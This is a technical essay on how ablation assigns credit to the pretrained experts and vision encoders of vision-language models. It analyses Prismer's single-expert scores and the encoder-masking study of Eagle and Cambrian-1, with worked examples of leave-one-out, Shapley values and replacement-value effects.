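# Crediting a vision-language model's reasoning to its pretrained experts by ablation, and what such credit can show

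## How removing a part is used to assign credit

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers build many of these models from separately pretrained networks, such as an image encoder, a depth estimator, a text detector and a language model. Researchers use ablation to find out what one part contributes. They remove or disable it, measure the change in the model's accuracy, and credit the part with that change. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, traced this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ in one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance.

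Suppose a model receives a photograph of a desk and correctly answers the question "Is the cup behind the laptop?" One of its parts, a depth expert, estimates how far each pixel lies from the camera, and someone claims that this expert made the answer possible. The obvious test is to switch the expert off and ask the model a few hundred similar questions, but the change in accuracy does not by itself confirm or refute the claim. Accuracy may stay the same because another part supplies the same information, or fall by 15 points because the model never had the chance to learn to do without the expert. The phrase "made possible" could also mean any of four different claims.

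### The usual assembly

The simplest design, and a popular one, couples a single vision encoder to a language model through a small connecting network, as in the models that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines. The vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, the visual tokens, and the language model reads these alongside the words of the question. Other models have several encoders. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, write such a model in one line:

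answer = LLM( proj( fusion( E₁(I), …, Eₙ(I) ) ), T )

Here I is the image, T is the question text, and E₁ to Eₙ are the vision encoders. The function "fusion" combines the encoders' outputs, for example by joining the vectors end to end, and "proj" converts the result into vectors the language model can take as input. "Fusion" and "proj" together make up the fusion module, the layers between the experts and the language model.

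Experts can be prediction networks as well as encoders. *Prismer* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) combines a vision encoder and a language model with up to six pretrained "task experts", which predict depth, surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces), edges, object labels, segmentation labels and the text in the image. The depth expert outputs a map with one number per pixel, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The text detector's result is also supplied as a map, in which every pixel of a detected word carries a numerical code for that word. A few convolution layers convert each map to a common format, and a module named the Experts Resampler compresses all of them into a fixed number of tokens, however many experts there are. The task experts stay frozen during training, which changes only the connecting pieces, about 20% of all the parameters.

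All these experts work from the same photograph. A depth estimator of this kind infers distance from the pixels rather than measuring it, and a good vision encoder may infer much the same thing, so some overlap between experts is likely.

The word "expert" has a second meaning in machine learning, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from their own. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts are sub-networks of one network. They are trained together on one objective, and a routing network selects which of them process each token. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) disabled combinations of the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight in each of 32 layers. In one early layer, removing a single expert cut accuracy by 16%, from an average of 87.8%, while removing all the others in that layer had little effect. That expert had no function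 assigned in advance, so its role became known only through ablation. A pretrained expert, by contrast, comes with a stated function, which is convenient but can lead to error. If a score on spatial questions falls after a part named "depth estimator" is removed, a reader may assume from the name alone that the loss of depth information caused the fall.

### From scores to credit

The score in these experiments is nearly always accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A spatial benchmark contains questions about where things are and how large or far apart they are. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses VSI-Bench, which covers relative distance and direction, route planning, object counts and room size. A text-in-image benchmark contains questions about words and numbers in the picture, on a sign, form or chart.

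Accuracy is averaged over all the questions in such a set, many of which may not depend on the part under study. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) examined pairs of objects in real photographs. When one object was clearly lower in the frame, it was closer to the camera in 76.3% of cases, so a model that cannot judge depth could score fairly well by always picking the lower object. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks step by step until no outlines remained. On one of them, RePOPE, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. A model stripped of its experts will therefore usually score well above zero, and only the points above that score can be credited to the experts.

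Let N be the set of parts under study, and let v(S) be the score when only the parts in S are active. Then v(N) is the score of the full model and v(∅) the score with none of the parts. The leave-one-out effect of part i is what the full model loses without it:

v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The add-one-in effect is what the part achieves on its own:

v({i}) − v(∅)

Covert and colleagues give both formulas for removing input features, and the same arithmetic applies to parts of a model. Wang and colleagues divide the leave-one-out effect by the full score, v(N), and call the ratio the Conditional Utilization Rate, or CUR. A negative CUR means the model does better without the encoder. Because the floor is not subtracted from the divisor, CUR can look modest for a part that matters a great deal. For example, if one encoder lifts a model from 40 to 70, its CUR is 30/70, or 43%.

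The interaction of parts i and j, given that the parts in S are already active, is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

A positive value indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy, as Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, explain.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it serves to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Suppose that the parts join the model one at a time in some order, and record how much the score rises at the moment part i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all n! possible orders:

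φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(B∪{i}) − v(B) ]

The sum runs over the orders, and B is the set of parts that come before i in each order. The values of all the parts add up to v(N) − v(∅), so no points are left over or counted twice.

These measures can give very different results. In an invented example, a model has two vision encoders that have learned much the same things. It scores 40 with neither encoder and 70 with either or both. The leave-one-out effect of each encoder is 70 − 70 = 0, so an experimenter who disables one, restores it and then disables the other would conclude that neither does anything, although the model loses 30 points when both are disabled. The add-one-in effect of each is 70 − 40 = 30, so the two effects total 60 points, although the encoders together add only 30. The Shapley value averages each encoder's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. The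 first one added contributes 30 points and the second none, so each gets 15. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the same problem for representations inside a language model. If two of them play an identical and critical role and one would suffice, leave-one-out assigns zero to both.

The reverse happens when two parts are useful only together. Suppose a depth expert and an object detector replace the two encoders, and the model has no other way to find objects or judge distance. The model needs the detector to identify which pixels belong to the cup and the depth expert to estimate how far away they are, so either part alone is of little use. It scores 40 with neither part, 40 with either alone, and 70 with both. (Muschalik and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which are both needed to fix a location.) The leave-one-out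 effect is now 30 for each part, and the add-one-in effect is zero. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which each part adds 15 points whether or not the other is present.

| Invented case | Neither | Either alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Add-one-in, each | Shapley, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable parts | 40 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 15 | −30 |
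| Only the pair helps | 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 15 | +30 |
| Independent parts | 40 | 55 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The Shapley value is 15 in every row. It divides the 30 points between the parts but doesn't show whether they duplicate each other, complement each other or simply add up. The interaction measures this. For two parts, it equals the leave-one-out effect minus the add-one-in effect, while the Shapley value is the average of those two effects. A study that reports only Shapley values therefore leaves out what a designer would most want to know before dropping an encoder.

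Leave-one-out effects for n parts take n + 1 scores, whereas exact Shapley values take a score for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, which is 32 for five encoders and 64 for six task experts. Wang and colleagues ran every subset of encoders, which is feasible when each run only requires switching parts off in a finished model. Training a new model for each subset would take far more compute. For large n, researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added.

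### Masking, retraining and swapping

The formulas use v(S), the score when only the parts in S are active, but don't specify what the experimenter does to the inactive parts. Different choices can give v(S) different meanings.

To mask a part, the experimenter replaces its output in the finished model with a fixed or unrelated value and does no further training. This measures how much that particular trained model depends on the part's output. In a retrained ablation, the experimenter trains the model again without the part and compares the two trained models. This tests whether a model built without the part could do as well, since the fusion module and the language model have the chance to learn to extract from the remaining experts what the missing one used to provide. Masking a depth expert might lower the score by 20 points, while retraining without it lowers the score by only 1. Both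 figures could be right, because the original model could have come to depend on the expert even though a model trained without it does nearly as well. Two training runs also differ by chance, so a gap of about a point after retraining means little unless the researchers repeated the runs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, faced a similar choice in crediting input features. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. When they removed features in a way that breaks the statistical ties between them, body mass index received no credit, as one would hope for a quantity the model never used. Keeping those ties gave it some credit, because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues concluded that neither method is right in general,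 and that the choice depends on whether the aim is to explain a particular model or to learn about the data behind it. Masking fits the first aim, while retrained ablation is closer to the second, because it measures what a part adds, for a given task and training recipe, beyond what the other parts could learn to provide.

A module swap replaces a part with another of the same kind, with or without retraining the connection. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) swaps one image encoder for another within the recipe of LLaVA, a widely used open model. The comparison shows which encoder works better in that recipe, but it doesn't measure how much either one contributes, because no version of the model goes without an encoder. Two encoders also tend to differ in several ways at once, such as training data, training objective and image resolution, and the swap measures only the combined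 effect of these differences.

Masking requires one more decision, the choice of a replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the common ones:

- Zeros: an array of zeros of the same shape takes the place of the part's output.
- The average: the part's mean output over many inputs takes its place.
- Another input's output: the experimenter runs the part on a different image, say, and inserts that result.

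The measured effect can depend heavily on how the part is ablated. Shapley averaging does not remove this dependence because, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out, the experimenter must choose an ablation method before the averaging starts.

### Carrying, using, needing and reasoning

In the example of the cup and the laptop, a person who credits the depth expert may mean that the expert's output contains the relevant information, that the model uses this information, that the model needs it, or that the expert performs the reasoning step. There can be strong evidence for one of these claims even when the next is false.

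Researchers test whether a network carries some piece of information by training probes, which are small classifiers, on its internal vectors. Zou and Marttinen probed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model without a separate depth expert, on rendered scenes in which the farther object had the vertical position that usually goes with the nearer one. The model named the closer object correctly in only 42.8% of these scenes, which is below chance. A probe that compared the visual tokens of the two objects got 99.0% right. It had been fitted on scenes where neither size nor height gave the answer away, so it could not have relied on those cues alone. In a matching test on real photographs, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when a grey image replaced the picture. The visual tokens therefore carried the depth order, even though the model often answered wrongly. Such cases may be common. *Encoded but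 Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that failures to use encoded visual evidence account for 84.4% of the errors of a LLaVA model and 70.0% of those of a Qwen model, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

Showing that a model uses a signal requires intervening on it. Zou and Marttinen pushed the tokens of the two objects further apart along the direction that the probe had found, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the misleading scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same intervention raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%. Even the larger gain shows only that the answer responds to an amplified depth signal, not that the signal shapes answers in ordinary operation.

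Zhou and colleagues paired ordinary pictures with edited ones, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. They copied the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary one, one layer at a time and without amplification. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying a state from the early or middle layers barely moved the output towards the edited count, although probes could often read that count in the middle layers. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. So probes can read information in a layer where it has almost no influence on the answer, at least through that last position.

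Masking an expert is an intervention, so a fall in the score is some evidence that the model used something in the expert's output, but it does not show what the model used. For example, a depth map shows the silhouettes of objects as well as their distances, and a model could answer more spatial questions correctly because the silhouettes helped it find the objects.

Saying that a model needs a part is a stronger claim than saying that it uses the part, because need depends on what would happen without it. In the invented example of the interchangeable encoders, the model might use the first encoder for every question and still not need it, since the second could take over. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model can also largely make up for weakened visual input. Conversely, a model can need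 a depth expert's tokens without using the depth information in them. A fusion module that has received those tokens on every training example may malfunction when they are removed, even if it never took anything about the particular image from them.

To reason about whether the cup is behind the laptop, the system has to locate both objects, look up their distances and compare them. Prismer's task experts process the image in advance and never receive the question, so the depth expert's output is the same whether or not the question mentions the cup. The language model has to select the two objects, because it is the first part to have both the question and the image information. Zou and Marttinen's probe results are consistent with this, though their models had no task experts. At the position where the language model produces its answer, the letter of the correct option became readable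 around the middle layers, with accuracy peaking at 91.3% in the Qwen model.

The expert and the language model could still split the reasoning in different ways. The expert might supply raw distances for the language model to compare, or it might already encode which objects stand in front of which, so that the language model only has to look up the right pair. If both arrangements gave the same answers, masking the expert could lower the score by the same number of points in each.

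## Prismer: adding one expert at a time

Liu and colleagues made an early, explicit attempt to work out which expert serves which kind of reasoning in Prismer, a model they released in March 2023 and described in a journal paper in January 2024. They named it after the optical prism because it "splits a single reasoning task into diverse domain-specific reasoning". They expected a text detector to make text-reading problems easy and an object detector to do the same for object recognition. They measured accuracy on a spatial benchmark and a text-in-image benchmark with none of the six task experts, with each one alone, and with all six together. On both benchmarks, each expert alone brought more than half of the gain from all six, whatever its speciality.

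### From expert outputs to tokens

The six task experts have 654 million parameters in total. Prismer uses only their predictions, which are image-like maps with 1 to 64 values per pixel.

| Expert | Network | Parameters | Values per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | DPT | 123M | 1 |
| Surface normals | NLL-AngMF | 72M | 3 |
| Edges | DexiNed | 35M | 1 |
| Segmentation | Mask2Former | 215M | 64 |
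| Text detection | CharNet | 89M | 64 |
| Object detection | UniDet | 120M | 64 |

Segmentation, text detection and object detection produce words, such as "chair" or the text on a sign. Prismer turns each word into a code by passing it through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compressing the resulting vector to 64 numbers. These codes fill the experts' maps, whose resolution Prismer reduces by a factor of four to save memory. Prismer also adds a code for each object so that two cups in one picture remain distinct.

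The maps are not fully independent. Where two detected objects overlap, Liu and colleagues use the depth expert to decide which label the shared pixels get. If a laptop partly hides a cup, the object map may therefore already show which is in front, so a test of "object detection alone" may include some help from the depth expert.

The Experts Resampler compresses the maps into 64 tokens. It starts from 64 learned vectors, called latents. Over four layers, each latent uses attention to gather information from the concatenated features of all the experts and from the other latents. The resulting tokens join the photograph's tokens, which bypass the Resampler, and the vision encoder's transformer layers process both together. The language model then receives the output. Small trainable networks called adaptors, one in each transformer layer, help the frozen parts work with the new input.

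For comparison, Liu and colleagues built PrismerZ, which has the same design as Prismer but no task experts and no Resampler. It comes close to Prismer on general benchmarks. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the big PrismerZ scores 77.5 and the big Prismer 78.4, while the small PrismerZ scores 76.6 and the small Prismer 76.8. They concluded that the good results come mainly from the pretrained vision encoder and language model, with a further boost from the task experts.

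### Scores for each expert

The experts should be more useful on more specialised tests. Liu and colleagues tested spatial reasoning with Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), in which the model judges whether a caption correctly describes a spatial relation in an image. Random guessing scores 50%. They tested text reading with Text-VQA, which asks about words and numbers in an image. They used the large Prismer, trained on VQAv2, without training it on either benchmark. *Converging Pathways* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Prismer, reports the same scores.

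| Experts | VSR | Gain over none | Text-VQA | Gain over none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PrismerZ) | 65.6 | – | 22.6 | – |
| Depth | 68.4 | 2.8 | 27.4 | 4.8 |
| Surface normals | 68.3 | 2.7 | 28.0 | 5.4 |
| Edges | 67.8 | 2.2 | 28.2 | 5.6 |
| Segmentation | 68.4 | 2.8 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| Text detection | 67.2 | 1.6 | 28.4 | 5.8 |
| Object detection | 68.3 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 5.8 |
| All six | 68.7 | 3.1 | 28.8 | 6.2 |

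Liu and colleagues read these results as evidence that each expert has its own role. They call object detection crucial on both benchmarks, depth a key contributor to spatial reasoning, and text detection a key contributor to reading, which they note agrees with human intuition. They also take the gap between Prismer and PrismerZ to show that the experts are pivotal in specialised tasks.

The scores fit this reading only loosely. On VSR, segmentation scores the same as depth, and surface normals score the same as object detection. On Text-VQA, the edge detector comes within 0.2 points of the text detector, although it recognises no words. An edge map at least shows the outlines of letters, but a depth map should show almost none of the lettering on a flat sign. Yet the depth expert alone adds 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for all six experts together.

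Some of Prismer's success against rival models doesn't depend on the task experts. Liu and colleagues point out that Prismer beats three earlier models on VSR, even though those models had trained on that benchmark. But PrismerZ, which has no task experts, also beats all three, scoring 65.6 against 63.0 for the best of them, ViLT. On Text-VQA, PrismerZ scores 22.6 and beats two of the three rivals, OFA (18.3) and BLIP-2 (15.7).

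### How much the experts overlap

If the experts contributed independently, their separate gains would add up to the joint gain. The separate gains add up to 14.8 points on VSR, where the joint gain is 3.1, and to 32.6 on Text-VQA, where the joint gain is 6.2. These sums are 4.8 and 5.3 times the joint gains. With six completely interchangeable experts, the sum would be exactly six times the joint gain.

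A rough calculation separates what the experts have in common from what each adds. Suppose that the presence of any expert at all brings a common gain c, and that expert i brings a further gain sᵢ of its own:

gain with expert i alone = c + sᵢ

gain with all six = c + s₁ + s₂ + … + s₆

The sum of the six separate gains includes the common part c six times and the joint gain includes it once, so they differ by 5c. This gives c = (14.8 − 3.1)/5 = 2.34 points on VSR and c = (32.6 − 6.2)/5 = 5.28 points on Text-VQA. The common part would then be about 75% of the joint gain on VSR and 85% on Text-VQA, leaving 0.76 and 0.92 points for the specific parts of all six experts combined. The calculation assumes that the specific parts simply add up, which cannot be confirmed from these scores. Even if they don't, the similar gains from such different experts still need an explanation.

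One explanation is that the maps share content. All six show the boundaries between objects in some form, which may help with many kinds of question. Another is that the gain comes mostly from the additional trained layers that process the experts' outputs, rather than from the outputs themselves. The Resampler's fixed size may also limit the joint gain, because six experts must share the 64 tokens that a single expert could use alone. The joint gain could therefore be less than the sum of the separate gains even if no two experts carried the same information.

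Liu and colleagues scored eight of the 64 possible sets of experts, none of them with five members. The published scores are therefore not enough to calculate the loss from dropping one expert out of six, which is the effect that matters most to a designer, or to calculate pairwise interactions or Shapley values. They do put an upper limit on that loss if adding an expert never lowers accuracy. Segmentation alone reaches 68.4 on VSR, so the five experts other than depth should score at least that, and dropping depth would lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Object detection alone reaches 28.4 on Text-VQA, so dropping the text detector would lower accuracy there by at most 0.4 points. The assumption is plausible when a new model is trained for each set of experts, but much less safe when experts are switched off in a finished model.

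### Depth against text detection

The best evidence for specialisation is that the depth and text-detection experts each beat the other on the benchmark that matches its name. Depth leads by 1.2 points on VSR and trails by 1.0 on Text-VQA. A gain that came only from having some expert or other would not produce this pattern. The result resembles a double dissociation, in which removing one part mainly harms one task and removing another mainly harms a different task, although here the experimenters added parts to a model without experts.

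Crossovers are common in these scores. Twelve pairs of experts have no tie on either benchmark, and in eleven of them the expert that scores higher on VSR scores lower on Text-VQA. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect this in about six. There may be a real trade-off between the benchmarks, but it doesn't follow the experts' specialities very well, since edges cross over with surface normals and segmentation with object detection. The largest crossover is still the one an observer would have predicted beforehand, between depth and text detection.

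Its size has to be compared with chance variation, because Liu and colleagues report one accuracy for each setting and no error bars. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With illustrative sizes of 1,000 captions for VSR and 5,000 questions for Text-VQA, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a VSR score near 68% and 0.6 points for a Text-VQA score near 28%. For the difference between two scores, treated as independent, it is about 2.1 points on VSR and 0.9 points on Text-VQA.

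With tests of these sizes, depth's lead of 1.2 points on VSR would be little more than half a standard error, and text detection's lead of 1.0 on Text-VQA would be just over one. The full crossover of 2.2 points would have a standard error of 2.3. The gain from all six experts on VSR would be about one and a half standard errors. The gains over PrismerZ on Text-VQA would be much more secure, at five standard errors or more, so the evidence is strongest that every expert helps on text questions, including the experts that read no text.

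Treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty, since every configuration answered the same questions. A paired test counts only the questions that one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong. On 1,000 captions, a lead of 1.2 points means 12 more correct answers. If the two configurations differ on 60 captions, 36 in favour of depth and 24 in favour of text detection, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. If they differ on only 20, split 16 to 4, the same lead is about 2.7 standard errors. The published averages are compatible with either case.

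Per-question results would also show whether the experts help on the same questions. Depth and text detection each add about five points on Text-VQA. They could be correcting the same answers, or the depth expert could help the model locate a sign while the text detector helps it read the sign. The experts' roles would be very different in these two cases, but the averages would be the same.

The text detector's lead may be small partly because of how Prismer handles its output. Prismer represents each word as 64 numbers on a reduced-resolution map, which the Resampler compresses further, so the exact spelling may be lost. On visual question answering, Liu and colleagues had the model rank the answers in a fixed list. If they did the same for Text-VQA, the model could not give an answer missing from the list, even if the detector had read it correctly. A weak result for the text detector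 inside Prismer therefore doesn't mean that text detection is of little use for reading.

### PrismerZ as a control

The common gain depends entirely on the comparison with PrismerZ, which has no experts and also has fewer trainable parameters. The large PrismerZ has 270 million and the large Prismer 360 million. According to Liu, the Resampler accounts for roughly 50 million of the difference. Adding the first expert therefore adds both new information and new trainable layers, and the 4.8-point gain on Text-VQA when depth is added could come from either.

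A better control would keep the Resampler and feed it maps that contain no information about the image. Liu and colleagues did this on a smaller scale. They trained the small version of Prismer on 3 million image-caption pairs instead of 12.7 million and tested it on VQAv2, using random noise in place of an expert's predictions. Liu gives the accuracies:

| Input during training and testing | VQAv2 accuracy |
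|---|---|
| Image only | 72.17 |
| Image and noise | 72.26 |
| Image and depth | 72.59 |
| Image, depth and noise | 72.58 |

Noise raised the score by 0.09 points, about a fifth of the 0.42-point gain from depth. Liu and colleagues call the improvement non-trivial and suggest that noise acts as a form of regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. The gain is so small that it may be due to chance. In another chapter of the thesis, on image classification, Liu repeated each training run three times and found ranges of 0.02 to 0.18 points around the average. Those networks were different and much smaller, but the results show that identical set-ups can easily differ by a tenth of a point.

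The same experiment gives good evidence that the content of the depth map matters. Accuracy was 72.44 when noise replaced 25% of the depth values, 72.52 when it replaced 10%, and 72.59 with no noise. All three models had the same layers, so extra layers alone would not produce this rise. Most of the depth expert's benefit on VQAv2 therefore seems to depend on correct depth values, as Liu and colleagues assume.

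This may not hold for the large model. Its gains from depth, 2.8 points on VSR and 4.8 on Text-VQA, are roughly seven and eleven times the gain in the small experiment, and neither benchmark has a noise control. The share of a fifth comes from a different model and different questions, so it can't be assumed to apply here. Training the large Prismer on six noise maps and testing it on VSR and Text-VQA would largely settle the question. If it scored near 28 on Text-VQA, little of the common gain would come from what the experts predict. A score near 22.6 would mean that the gain comes from their predictions.

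Other tests of the small model show how strongly an expert's apparent value depends on the fusion module. With three experts (depth, normals and segmentation) and the standard Resampler, the model reached 72.79, 0.62 points above image-only training. When Liu and colleagues replaced the learned Resampler with random sampling of the experts' features, accuracy fell to 72.24, almost exactly the image-only score. When they kept the Resampler but increased its latents from 64 to 256, accuracy fell to 68.07, about four points below the image-only score. The photographs and expert predictions were the same in each test, so an experimenter who tried only one design could have concluded that the three experts help, make no difference or do harm.

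### One trained model or several

Liu and colleagues do not state whether each single-expert score in the main experiment came from a model trained with that expert alone or from one finished Prismer with the other five experts switched off. Liu describes the experiment in the same words, so this important detail remains unclear.

The description suggests that Liu and colleagues tested a single finished model with each expert. They write that they took the large Prismer, trained on VQAv2, and evaluated it "in combination with each individual task expert". They list architecture details for Prismer and PrismerZ in two sizes, but not for any version with one expert. The large Prismer also took eight days to train on 32 graphics processors, and they used the small model and less data for their other analyses to save time, so six more large training runs for a single table would be surprising.

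Liu and colleagues report as a limitation that Prismer "entangles" the features of all the experts present in pretraining, so running it with only some of them notably lowers performance. They also tried a training objective meant to let the model work with any number of experts, but it lowered accuracy after fine-tuning. Yet the single-expert scores, with five of the six experts missing, are at most 1.5 points below the full model on either benchmark, and depth alone is within 0.3 points of it on VSR. Given the reported limitation, one would expect them to be much lower. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues give no figures for the drop, and it may have occurred on other tasks such as captioning.

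If all the scores came from one finished model, the experiment is a form of masking, and PrismerZ is the wrong baseline. Measuring the add-one-in effect requires the score of the same model with every expert switched off. PrismerZ was trained separately, so each expert's gain over it would include the effects of all the differences between the two training runs, which could explain why the gains are so similar. Comparing experts with each other would be safer, because their scores would come from the same weights. But each score would also depend on how well the Resampler works without inputs it always had in training, and some experts may leave it with input closer to its training input than others do.

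If Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each expert, the gains are add-one-in effects with retraining. The reported drop is then not a problem, and the results mean that a model trained with almost any one of these experts can do nearly as well as one trained with all six. The small experiment, which did use separate training, shows a similar overlap. Depth alone brought 0.42 of the 0.65 points gained with six experts. However, chance differences between training runs would affect every comparison between experts, including the crossover. The scores would also be little guide to how far the six-expert Prismer relies on any one expert. Sharing the pretraining but fine-tuning separately for each expert would combine some of the problems of both arrangements.

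Liu and colleagues also replaced Prismer's segmentation expert with one trained on a different dataset, without retraining Prismer itself. They encoded the new expert's labels with the same language model as before, and performance again dropped notably. The new expert still divided the image into labelled regions, but the model had lost the particular set of labels that its Resampler had learned to interpret. A masking test that removed the original segmentation expert would include this kind of disruption in its result.

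## Masking encoders in finished models: Eagle, Cambrian-1 and DeepSeek-VL

The study by Wang and colleagues is clearly a masking study, unlike the Prismer experiment, because they replaced the outputs of chosen vision encoders in finished models with zeros. They scored every combination of encoders, so their results are enough to calculate the leave-one-out effects and interactions that are missing for Prismer.

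The main models tested come from three families of open models. Eagle-X5 7B has five encoders, Eagle-X4 8B Plus and Cambrian-1 8B have four each, and DeepSeek-VL 7B has two. CLIP, SigLIP and ConvNeXt learned from matching images with text, DINOv2 from images alone, SAM from outlining objects, and Pix2Struct from screenshots. EVA-02 is a general-purpose encoder. The fifteen benchmarks fall into four categories: general questions about images, questions that need outside knowledge, reading text and charts ("OCR & Chart"), and "vision-centric" questions about visual detail, including spatial relations. A model's score in a category is its average over the benchmarks in that category.

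Besides CUR, the leave-one-out effect as a share of the full score, Wang and colleagues define the Information Gap, which is the difference between the largest and the smallest CUR in a model:

Information Gap = maxᵢ CUR(i) − minⱼ CUR(j)

They take a large gap as a sign that a few encoders do most of the work while others are underused.

### How much the models lose

Eagle-X5 scores 64.93 overall with all five encoders active. With only EVA-02 and ConvNeXt active, it scores 62.48, a loss of 3.8%. The size of the loss depends on which three encoders are masked. EVA-02 and ConvNeXt are the best of the ten possible pairs, picked after the fact on the same benchmarks, and the worst pair scores about 37.6, a loss of 42%. Wang and colleagues describe the 3.8% loss as graceful degradation and as evidence that the encoders are largely redundant, but it shows only that Eagle-X5 can do without the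 three encoders masked in that test.

Text reading gives the most extreme results. In the ICLR 2026 version of their study, Wang and colleagues report that masking EVA-02 in Eagle-X4 cuts the OCR & Chart score from 71.92 to 5.17, a CUR of 92.8%. Masking CLIP raises the score slightly, to 71.97, so the Information Gap is 92.89%. In Eagle-X5, however, EVA-02 has a CUR of only 13% on the same category, and ConvNeXt has the highest at 30%. An encoder's CUR therefore applies only to the trained model in which it was measured and can't be carried over even to a closely related one.

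On knowledge questions the CURs are small and similar, which Wang and colleagues attribute to encoders that are largely interchangeable. Much of this comes from how CUR is calculated. Eagle-X5 scores 54.79 on knowledge with all its encoders and 43.69 with none, so an encoder that supplied everything the model gets from the image would have a CUR of only about 20%. On OCR & Chart, where the score with no encoders is 7.52, the same encoder would have a CUR of 89%. EVA-02 has a lower CUR on knowledge than on OCR & Chart, but masking it removes a larger share of what the encoders add. The knowledge score falls by 3.72 points, which is a CUR of 7% but a third of the 11.10 points that the five encoders add in total. The OCR & Chart score falls by 8.89 points, which is a CUR of 13% but only 15% of what the five encoders add.

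The ratio can also make a trivial difference look large. I-MoF 13B, a model with two encoders, has an Information Gap of about 81% on OCR & Chart, but it scores only 4.3 with both encoders and 0.8 without CLIP, so it can hardly read text in either case.

### Zeros or an average

The choice of replacement value has the largest effect in the study. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the masking in Eagle-X4 on four benchmarks, using an average instead of zeros. The benchmarks include TextVQA, the text-reading test also used for Prismer, and MMVP, which tests fine visual differences.

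| Active encoders in Eagle-X4 | Replacement | MMBench | MMVP | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | – | 71.39 | 71.00 | 80.16 | 66.29 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct | Zeros | 70.10 | 70.67 | 80.16 | 66.15 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct | Average | 69.85 | 70.00 | 79.97 | 65.90 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | Zeros | 70.62 | 70.67 | 79.64 | 65.91 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | Average | 69.85 | 69.00 | 79.59 | 65.86 |
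| EVA-02 | Zeros | 62.29 | 66.00 | 72.06 | 10.67 |
| EVA-02 | Average | 69.76 | 69.00 | 79.97 | 65.96 |

The two methods agree closely until only EVA-02 remains. The TextVQA score then falls to 10.67 with zeros but stays at 65.96, almost the full score, with the average. ConvNeXt is therefore worth 55 points to a model that already has EVA-02 when measured with zeros, but nothing when measured with the average.

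The way Eagle combines its encoders suggests why. According to *Eagle* (2024), which introduced the models, the developers chose plain channel concatenation: at each position in the image, the encoders' vectors stand end to end in one long vector. A small network then converts this vector for the language model. If xᵢ is the vector from encoder i, the first layer of that network computes

W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ + bias

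Each xᵢ is the sum of its average over many images, mᵢ, and a deviation xᵢ − mᵢ that depends on the image. Setting xᵢ to zero removes both. The deviation carries the information about the image, but Wᵢmᵢ is a constant that the later layers have always received, in effect part of the bias. Without this constant, those layers may process even the intact encoders' signals wrongly. Replacing xᵢ with mᵢ removes only the information. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, used this kind of replacement to define an earlier "conditional utilization rate" for networks with two types of input. They cut one branch off from the other by giving the fusion layers the other branch's average over the training set.

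Wang and colleagues write only that masking replaces the features with "their element-wise mean", without specifying what the mean is taken over. If they averaged over a dataset, the replacement contains nothing about the particular image. If they averaged over the positions within each image, it still contains a summary of that image, perhaps including that it shows a shop sign and even something about the lettering. They could also have averaged an encoder's whole output into a single number, but this would remove the usual pattern across channels and probably disturb the fusion module much as zeros do, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores.

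They conclude from the test that the other encoders are redundant and that zeroing is a valid but "more stringent" way to measure contributions. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the test used an average over the dataset, the high scores do show that this model can manage without image information from the other three encoders, at least on these benchmarks. But zeroing removes no more image information than a dataset average does, so it would be more disruptive rather than stricter. If the test used an average within each image, zeroing would remove more information, but the averages would still supply some, so the high scores would not show that the masked encoders are redundant.

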